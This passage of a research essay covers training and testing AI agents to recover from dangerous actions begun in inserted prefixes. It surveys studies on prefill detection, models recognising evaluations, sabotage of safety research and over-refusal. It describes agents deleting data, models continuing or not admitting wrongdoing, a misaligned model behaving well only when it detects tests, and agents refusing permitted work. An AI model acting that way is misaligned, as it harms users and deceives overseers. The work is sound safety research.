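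The inserted sentences in these experiments argued against harm, whereas a dangerous prefix leads towards it. But a policy may still disregard a dangerous prefix because it doesn't fit, as these models did with the inserted sentences. The policy would then earn the reward for recovery without recognising the danger.

### Moving a whole chain of reasoning

Longer insertions can have a strong effect even in the wrong context. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the model's reasoning from another decision where it had chosen a different move. They then made the model name a move immediately.

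Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for the situation in the prompt. This was true even when the researchers transplanted only the first tenth of the reasoning. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its move in 5.8% of cases.

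A single handwritten sentence, to the effect that the model should double-check and that its second choice was the correct move, also often switched the model's move. It did so every time when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more.

This seems to contradict the blackmail results, but the model in the grid experiment had to answer at once, while the models in the blackmail scenario could keep reasoning and return to their plan. The handwritten sentence also named a specific move instead of expressing general doubt. For recovery training, the grid results suggest that a long prefix from the wrong context can still lead a policy well off course, which gives it something to recover from. They don't show that the policy processes such a prefix as it would its own live text.

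### Writing the danger under a temporary instruction

Asking the policy for a dangerous action uses much less compute than sampling until one appears. The trainer adds an instruction such as "Delete the largest volume without inspecting it" and lets the policy write up to the delete command. The trainer then removes the instruction and starts the training episode from the remaining text. Each prefix takes one attempt if the policy complies, but a policy with good safety training may refuse, especially when the danger is obvious.

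The remaining problem is that text which is likely under the instruction may be unlikely without it. If x is the ordinary context and I the instruction, the gap for a text y is:

gap = ln π(y | x, I) − ln π(y | x)

Suppose a 200-token prefix has a total surprise of 90 nats with the instruction and 130 without it. The rarity of the danger accounts for about 8.5 nats of the 40-nat gap, and the other 31.5 come from side effects of the instruction. For example, the policy may have skipped remarks it usually makes, or gone straight to the deletion because the instruction already specified what to do.

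In principle, the trainer could correct for this by writing many instructed prefixes and keeping each dangerous one with a probability proportional to e^(−gap). With enough samples, the result would approach that of resampling. But if the gaps differ by tens of nats, one or two prefixes will receive nearly all the weight.

Models can notice this kind of mismatch. In their preference experiments, Wang and colleagues asked each model to favour a particular option, then removed the request and used the model's response as a prefill. Claude Opus 4.5 still disowned some of its prefills, although it had written them all.

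In a follow-up, the researchers put five of the model's ordinary answers before the request, which removed most of the difference. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for text in its reasoning, from 35% to 0% for the opening of its answer, and from 9% to 0% for complete earlier turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 89% to 4% for text in its reasoning and from 66% to 3% for the opening of its answer.

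The visible marker that Opus 4.5 usually cited came before the reasoning in both versions, so the marker alone cannot explain why detection was so much higher without the examples. The examples also made models somewhat less likely to turn back from the inserted position, though this effect was smaller.

For an agent, the examples would be excerpts from its own transcripts on similar tasks, including its usual commands and layout. They are easy to collect because they can come from harmless runs. Even if the policy then treats the prefix as its own, the trainer would still have to measure surprise with the instruction removed.

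A misleading hint may produce more natural mistakes than an order to make them. Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint had worked, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint and had the model continue from longer and longer portions of that reasoning.

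The model gave the wrong answer more often as it received more of the reasoning, usually with a gradual increase. The bias was subtle enough that the model did not immediately backtrack. This is close to what recovery training needs, because the text contains a mistake that still seems plausible to the policy after the hint is removed.

In the disk example, the trainer could add a temporary note saying that a colleague believes the largest volume is an old test copy. The policy would then treat the volume as it normally treats an old test copy. The trainer would keep the runs in which the policy deletes the volume without mentioning the note, then remove the note from those runs. The deletion would come from a false belief, as in the original example, not from an order to act recklessly.

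Some traces of the hint would probably remain. The agent might state its belief more confidently than the visible evidence allows. In the experiments with the professor, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted reasoning. If every dangerous prefix comes from a hinted run, the policy could learn to recover when a transcript contains unusually few second thoughts. The trainer can weaken this cue by adding accurate notes to some harmless tasks, such as a note that certain build files have expired, and then removing the notes the same way it removes the hints.

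### Restating another model's prefix

If the trainer already has a suitable dangerous prefix, perhaps from an incident report or a weaker model, the policy can restate the prefix's reasoning in its own words while keeping the facts, the order of events and the effects of the commands. The trainer keeps the tool results unchanged, checks that the danger is still present, and computes the surprise of the new text with the rewriting request removed from the context. This takes about one generation and one check per prefix, plus further attempts if the policy refuses or corrects the mistake.

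Restating the prefix changes its style more than the decision it contains. In the earlier audit example, a good restatement might remove most of the 85 nats of excess surprise in the reasoning and layout. It would leave the 12 nats in the delete command unless the new reasoning made that command a more natural next step. The policy also writes the restatement in response to a temporary request, so the new text may be less likely under the policy once that request is removed.

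Language models tend to make text more predictable when they rewrite it. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models rewrote personal stories whose average perplexity was 22.8. It fell to 17.7 for GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which means that mean surprise fell by about 0.25, 0.10 and 0.04 nats per token. But the paper used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to calculate perplexity, so the figures show that the stories became more ordinary, but not necessarily more like what each rewriting model would have written.

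Supervised fine-tuning has a similar mismatch, because the example answers usually come from another source. *Mind the Gap* (2025) rewrites the examples to bring them closer to what the model in training would write, then uses importance weights to correct for the remaining difference. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a rewriter, which is a frozen copy of the target model with a small set of added weights.

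A recovery trainer could adapt this approach by rewarding the rewriter when the prefix keeps its dangerous command and has the same excess surprise as the policy's own text. Rewarding the lowest possible surprise would be a mistake, because text that is too predictable can also look foreign.

### Side effects of paraphrasing

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* and found that paraphrasing a model's earlier reasoning can change how it reasons afterwards. They took correct solutions, cut them at five points between 10% and 90% of their length, and altered them in one of seven ways. The model that had written the solution then continued it eight times. For the paraphrases, a different model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, rewrote everything up to the cut. The experiment therefore replaced a model's own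 wording with another model's, while a recovery trainer wants to put another writer's text into the policy's own wording.

The models usually still reached the right answer, but paraphrasing generally lowered their success on mathematics problems more than inserting a false fact or random characters did. Changes in meaning probably explain little of this drop, since GPT-5.1 judged 93% of a sample of the mathematics paraphrases equivalent to the originals.

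Paraphrasing also shortened the reasoning of seven of the nine models. Three produced about 60% less text than in their original solutions, and four produced 22% to 44% less. The other two produced more than three times as much, though one of them did so after every kind of alteration.

Part of the effect may arise because the paraphrases express less doubt. About 15% of sentences in unaltered reasoning expressed doubt about what came before, compared with 7% in the paraphrased text and 8% in what the models wrote next. The models seem to have continued in the more confident style. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after the paraphrase raised the success rate by an average of three percentage points when the first tenth of the reasoning was paraphrased, but made almost no difference when the first nine tenths were.

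A linear classifier on the models' internal activations could also tell paraphrased reasoning from untouched reasoning with up to 99.6% accuracy, higher than for most of the other alterations. So even a faithful paraphrase can leave a clear cue if another model writes it.

Having the policy write the paraphrase should reduce this cue, but it may not restore the lost doubt. Von Recum and colleagues used instructions that required a complete account with no logical gaps, and a policy following similar instructions might also remove its own hesitations. This matters for recovery because the agent often begins to turn back with a remark such as "I should check whether anything still uses this volume." The trainer can count such remarks in the paraphrased prefixes and in the policy's ordinary runs. If the paraphrased prefixes have too few, the trainer can include examples of the policy's own reasoning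 in the paraphrasing request. Paraphrasing some harmless prefixes as well would keep the traces of paraphrasing from becoming a sign of danger.

Restating also combines well with resampling. The policy restates the reasoning up to the delete command, then writes the next step many times without any special instruction. If it sends the command in one attempt out of ten, the trainer can keep that attempt, and both the decision and the wording will come from the policy. If it never sends the command in several hundred attempts, it probably would not make this mistake in this situation, and the trainer should look for a different one.

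## Testing whether the trained agent responds to the danger or to the style

Rewriting or resampling the prefixes makes the policy less likely to learn the foreignness rule, but the trainer still has to check which rule it learned. The test has to include the two cases in the earlier table that training didn't cover, one where the agent's own text leads into danger and one where foreign text leads into harmless work.

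A limited search found no study that fills all four cells for an agent trained to recover from inserted dangers, though one may exist. Wu and colleagues filled the two dangerous cells by comparing inserted errors with natural ones. They did not penalise a model for announcing a nonexistent mistake if the step it then wrote was correct. Peng and colleagues tested foreign dangerous prefixes and requests with no prefix, but no dangerous prefixes written by the policy itself. Wang and colleagues came closest to the full design, since their regression crossed the stance of a prefill with its wording. But their models had no recovery training, and most of the prefills only expressed everyday preferences.

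### Building the four cells

For the disk-space agent, the trainer starts with dangerous deletions that the trained policy itself made on servers outside the training set. If there are too few, the trainer uses resampling to get more. Each prefix ends just after the delete command. The trainer should keep a prefix whether or not the policy later cancelled the deletion, because keeping only the runs that ended badly would select the hardest cases for the agent.

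Each dangerous prefix then needs a harmless counterpart, in which the volume really is an old test copy. If the servers differ only in something the agent has not looked at yet, such as how many customers are connected to the volume, the two prefixes contain exactly the same tokens. Their style is therefore identical, and the agent can tell the situations apart only by checking the server.

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) similarly built matched tasks for tool-using agents in *AgentBoundary*. They started from a harmful task and generated versions that kept the same tools and workflow but varied whether the task looked risky and whether the agent was allowed to do it. Human reviewers confirmed the contrast between permitted work that looked risky and forbidden work that looked routine in 98.0% of cases.

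Another model fills the foreign column by rewriting the agent's reasoning in a different style, without changing the facts, commands or tool results. Both twins use the same rewrite. Wang and colleagues told their rewriting models to keep the position and approximate length, and to break off mid-sentence where the original did, then discarded any rewrite whose stance had flipped or become unclear. For the disk agent, the equivalent check is that the rewrite still contains the same command and the same belief about the volume.

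Restyling changes how the mistake is written but not the mistake itself, so the effect of a harder mistake can't be confused with the effect of style. Without this matching, a comparison could be very misleading, as two published results show. After RECAP training, DSLlama-8B gave safe answers 98.7% of the time when it continued another model's unsafe reasoning. In *Self-ReSET*, a rebuilt version of RECAP with the same base model scored 45.5% after 500 tokens of that model's own unsafe reasoning.

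The 53-point difference cannot be attributed to authorship alone, because the two tests also used different requests and different judges. The first used plainly harmful requests, while the second used disguised ones that the untrained model had probably already answered unsafely. The second result also depended heavily on where the prefix ended, falling from 72.4% after 50 tokens to 40.7% after all of the unsafe reasoning. A test of an agent therefore needs the same tasks and cut points in every cell, and preferably several cut points.

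The trainer can measure the effect of the kind of mistake by also testing the agent on prefixes exactly as the training generator wrote them. Suppose the agent recovers from 94% of these, from 92% of its own mistakes in foreign wording, and from 35% of its own mistakes in its own wording. Nearly all of the gap between 94% and 35% then comes from the wording. If the agent recovered from only 40% of its own mistakes in foreign wording, nearly all of the gap would come from the kind of mistake, and rewording the training prefixes would help little.

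Restyling may have side effects. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrased reasoning expressed less doubt. This could make an agent less likely to turn back and so hide part of a style effect. The trainer can check for this by having the policy paraphrase some of its own prefixes under the same instructions.

The score should depend on the server's state, since an agent may report a cancellation that came too late. The agent recovers if it cancels the dangerous deletion while the data can still be saved. It makes a needless interruption if it cancels or undoes a harmless deletion. Pausing to check the volume does not count as a needless interruption, because a deletion that takes several minutes leaves time to check first. If the deletion took nine seconds, cancelling before checking would be sensible, and the harmless row would measure reasonable caution instead.

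Evaluations also need to distinguish failures of skill from excessive caution. Yang and colleagues counted a failure as over-refusal only if the agent refused, stopped or avoided a necessary step when it could still have finished the job safely. By that standard, failing a harmless job because of a mistyped command does not count as over-refusal.

### Baselines and unfamiliar text

The trainer should run the untrained policy on the same prefixes, because that policy may already treat foreign text differently. Prefixes written by the trained policy will be slightly foreign to the untrained one, so it helps to collect some from the untrained policy too and run both policies on both sets.

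Testing the agent on prefixes from a generator not used in training shows how widely it applies what it learned. If it recovers from the training generator's prefixes but not the new generator's, it may have learned the training generator's writing style. If it recovers from both but not from its own dangerous deletions, it may be reacting to any text it didn't write. The new generator should come from a different model family, since a smaller model from the same family may write much like the training generator.

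Ordinary rollouts with no prefix show how often the agent still starts a dangerous deletion and how often it finishes its work. These rollouts should be repeated at several points in training, because a single early test can favour the wrong method. Peng and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning was ahead of RECAP at first on requests with no prefix, and that RECAP overtook it only later.

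An exaggerated style can serve as a final check. Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite prefills in several styles, including pirate dialect. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 93.2% of the pirate versions, while DeepSeek V3 disowned none. If the disk agent finishes a harmless deletion begun by a prefix in pirate dialect, ordinary differences in wording are probably not triggering its recoveries. If it stops instead, the result is harder to interpret, because such extreme text may draw a model into role-play, as Wang and colleagues warn.

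### Working out the effects

Suppose the trainer runs 200 trials in each cell and gets these results. The rates are invented. The standard error of each rate p, √(p(1 − p)/200), is in brackets in percentage points.

| | Own wording | Foreign wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous:** the agent recovers | 35% (3.37) | 92% (1.92) |
| **Harmless:** the agent interrupts needlessly | 3% (1.21) | 40% (3.46) |

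The agent appears to do very well in the two cells that match training. It recovers from 92% of foreign dangerous prefixes and needlessly interrupts only 3% of its own harmless work. A trainer who tested only these cells would see an 89-point difference between the dangerous and harmless cases and might well release the agent.

All four cells measure how often the agent turns back, so the effect of danger is the average rise in that rate from the harmless row to the dangerous row:

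danger = ½ · [(92 − 40) + (35 − 3)] = 42 points

The effect of authorship is the average rise from own to foreign wording:

authorship = ½ · [(92 − 35) + (40 − 3)] = 47 points

The interaction is the amount by which authorship matters more when there is danger:

interaction = (92 − 35) − (40 − 3) = 20 points

If the trials are independent, the standard error of the interaction is:

√(1.92² + 3.37² + 3.46² + 1.21²) ≈ 5.3 points

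The other two effects are averages of two differences, so their standard errors are half as large, about 2.7 points. The 95% intervals are roughly 37 to 47 points for danger, 42 to 52 for authorship and 10 to 30 for the interaction.

The agent responds to both danger and authorship, so it follows neither the danger rule nor the foreignness rule perfectly. It has learned something about danger, since it turns back from its own dangerous deletions much more often than from its own harmless ones. But its own dangerous deletions matter most after deployment, and it still lets 65% of them run.

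The interaction is harder to interpret because it depends on the scale. Foreign wording multiplies the odds of turning back by about 21 in the dangerous row and about 22 in the harmless row, so a logistic regression, which works with odds, would show essentially no interaction. That would not mean the training worked, because authorship would still have a large effect. The decision should rest mainly on the 57-point gap in the dangerous row, which has a standard error of 3.9 points.

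A large interaction on either scale helps detect the rule "recover when the text is both dangerous and foreign". An agent following that rule might recover in 92% of trials with dangerous foreign text but in only 3% to 5% of the other trials.

The baseline shows how much of the pattern came from training. Suppose the untrained policy recovers from 20% of the foreign dangerous prefixes and 15% of its own, and needlessly interrupts 5% of the foreign harmless prefixes and 3% of its own. Its authorship effect is then 3.5 points, so training added 43.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.4. Training also raised recovery from the agent's own dangerous deletions, the case that matters, from 15% to 35%. But it raised recovery from foreign ones by 72 points, and a test without the agent's own prefixes would overstate the improvement by measuring only that larger gain.

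These standard errors assume 200 different prefixes per cell. If the trainer instead sampled ten continuations from each of 20 prefixes, and outcomes from the same prefix were correlated at 0.5, each cell would give about as much information as 36 independent trials. Wang and colleagues accounted for repeated questions by giving each question its own baseline in their main regression. The trainer could do the same for each prefix.

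A second agent might produce a pattern that clears the training:

| | Own wording | Foreign wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous:** the agent recovers | 88% | 91% |
| **Harmless:** the agent interrupts needlessly | 3% | 5% |

The effect of danger is now 85.5 points and the effect of authorship is 2.5, each with a standard error of 1.8. In the dangerous row, the gap is 3 points (95% interval about −3 to 9). This makes a gap much larger than 9 points unlikely, but it doesn't show that wording has no influence. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 800 trials per cell. The result applies only to the kinds of danger in the test.

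### Scores that look better than they are

An agent that has memorised the training generator's habits can score highly on a prefilled test set from the same generator, as in the test by Zhou and colleagues. New tasks do not solve this if the same model writes the prefixes in the same way.

An agent that refuses too often can also look as if it has learned to recover. In *AgentBoundary*, GPT-5.5 was safe on 99.5% of routine-looking forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of risky-looking permitted ones. Such failures often seem to come from caution rather than inability. Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, while a version without its usual restrictions completed 90.2%. The unrestricted version was also less safe on the forbidden tasks, at 66.4% compared with 97.4%. Incompetence can raise a safety score too. SmolLM3-3B handled only 2.6% of all the tasks correctly,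 yet Yang and colleagues scored it as safe on 78.7% of the routine-looking forbidden ones, presumably because it rarely got far enough to do damage.

In the crossed test, an agent that cancels every deletion has a danger effect of zero, because it cancels safe deletions as often as dangerous ones. It also shows no effect of authorship and scores 100% in both dangerous cells, so a trainer who looked only at the dangerous row would mistake it for an ideal agent.

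Testing without prefixes avoids the problem of foreign text but may produce too few dangerous actions to measure how often the agent recovers. If the agent starts a dangerous deletion once in 5,000 runs, 10,000 runs will contain about two. Even if it recovers both times, its true recovery rate could plausibly be as low as 22%, because an agent with that rate would recover both times about 5% of the time. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points could take about 96 dangerous deletions, or 480,000 runs.

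Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had this difficulty with a more serious kind of misbehaviour in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They placed four models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. Without confirmed sabotage, they had no real examples for tuning the grader and couldn't see whether a model would turn back partway through. A result like this is encouraging about how often models start to misbehave, but it doesn't show whether they would recover after starting.

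### Evaluations that continue a misaligned run

Some safety evaluations insert a run in which an agent has begun to do something seriously wrong, then test whether the model carries on. These continuation evaluations supply dangerous cases that rarely occur naturally, but they fill only the foreign dangerous cell. They are especially unreliable after recovery training with inserted prefixes, because the training and the evaluation then share a cue, and an agent that had learned the foreignness rule would score highly.

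Wang and colleagues tested recognition on misbehaviour transcripts from such an evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked them for realism until they passed. The model under test then wrote its next message, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether that message continued the misbehaviour and whether it admitted the earlier actions were wrong.

GPT-5.2 avoided continuing in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Models admitted the earlier wrongdoing much less often. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at about 48%, and most models were below 10%. Staying silent would be an important failure for the disk agent, because an employee who isn't told about the deletion cannot check what was lost.

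Newer models may score higher because they are more inclined to return to acceptable behaviour. Wang and colleagues point out that the models may also have become better at recognising misbehaviour, inserted text or evaluations. A misaligned model could pass by behaving well only when it detected an insertion, though it would have to distinguish inserted runs from real ones very reliably.

A model may act differently just because it suspects that text has been inserted. When a system prompt warned Claude Opus 4.5 that some of its earlier text might not be its own, its resistance to opposing prefills rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the text appeared. The prompt also told the model not to let such text steer it, so suspicion may not explain the whole increase. Without a warning, detection and resistance were almost unrelated across models, which suggests that suspicion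 has less influence in ordinary use.

Wang and colleagues asked each model who wrote the earlier messages, but this does not solve the problem because the answer captures only explicit recognition. They mention that Kirk, Souly and colleagues later developed a similar evaluation in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026).

Varying the wording would test more directly how authorship affects the model's behaviour. The evaluator could rewrite each transcript in several versions, ranging from another model's usual style to a close imitation of the tested model's own, and do the same with harmless transcripts. If the model continues the misbehaviour more often as the style becomes more familiar, part of its original score was probably due to the unfamiliar wording. This test works even for misbehaviour the model has never been seen to begin, although an imitation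 may still contain choices the model would not make.

The environment needs the same control. Souly and colleagues took tasks from their staff's use of a coding agent and reran them in a simulated environment. Models could barely tell the simulated runs from the real ones, with the best reaching 62% accuracy. But even in this environment, the models found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use. All four cells of the crossed test should run in the same environment, so that signs of a test cannot explain a difference between them.

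### What to change after the test

An agent can show several of these results at once. The agent in the worked example shows the first two, so its next round of training should include both its own dangerous deletions and foreign text that it ought to continue.

| Test result | Likely reason | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers from its own mistakes in foreign wording but not in its own wording | The agent relies on style or likelihood | Have the policy resample or restate the training prefixes, and include dangerous openings from its own runs |
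| Interrupts harmless work mainly when the wording is foreign | Foreign text nearly always called for a reversal in training | Add foreign prefixes that the agent should continue |
| Recovers from another model's mistakes but not from its own, even in the same wording | The agent's own mistakes are harder for it to notice | Train on its current failures, and reward checks that bring in new evidence |
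| Interrupts harmless work in any wording | The agent has become too cautious in general | Add harmless deletions on similar servers, and reward finishing the job |
| Recovers with the training generator's prefixes but not with a new generator's | The agent has learned one writer's habits or formatting | Use several generators, and compare the raw tokens for leftover formatting |
| Does well after prefixes but starts more dangerous actions without them | Too many training episodes began with the opening already written | Use fewer prefixes, and vary where they end |
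| Rarely recovers in any wording | The agent has not learned to recover, or the danger is too far advanced | Start with earlier cut points, and check that the prefix still leaves time to act |
| Shows no clear gap, but the intervals are wide | The test has too few distinct prefixes | Resample more of the policy's own dangerous openings before deciding |
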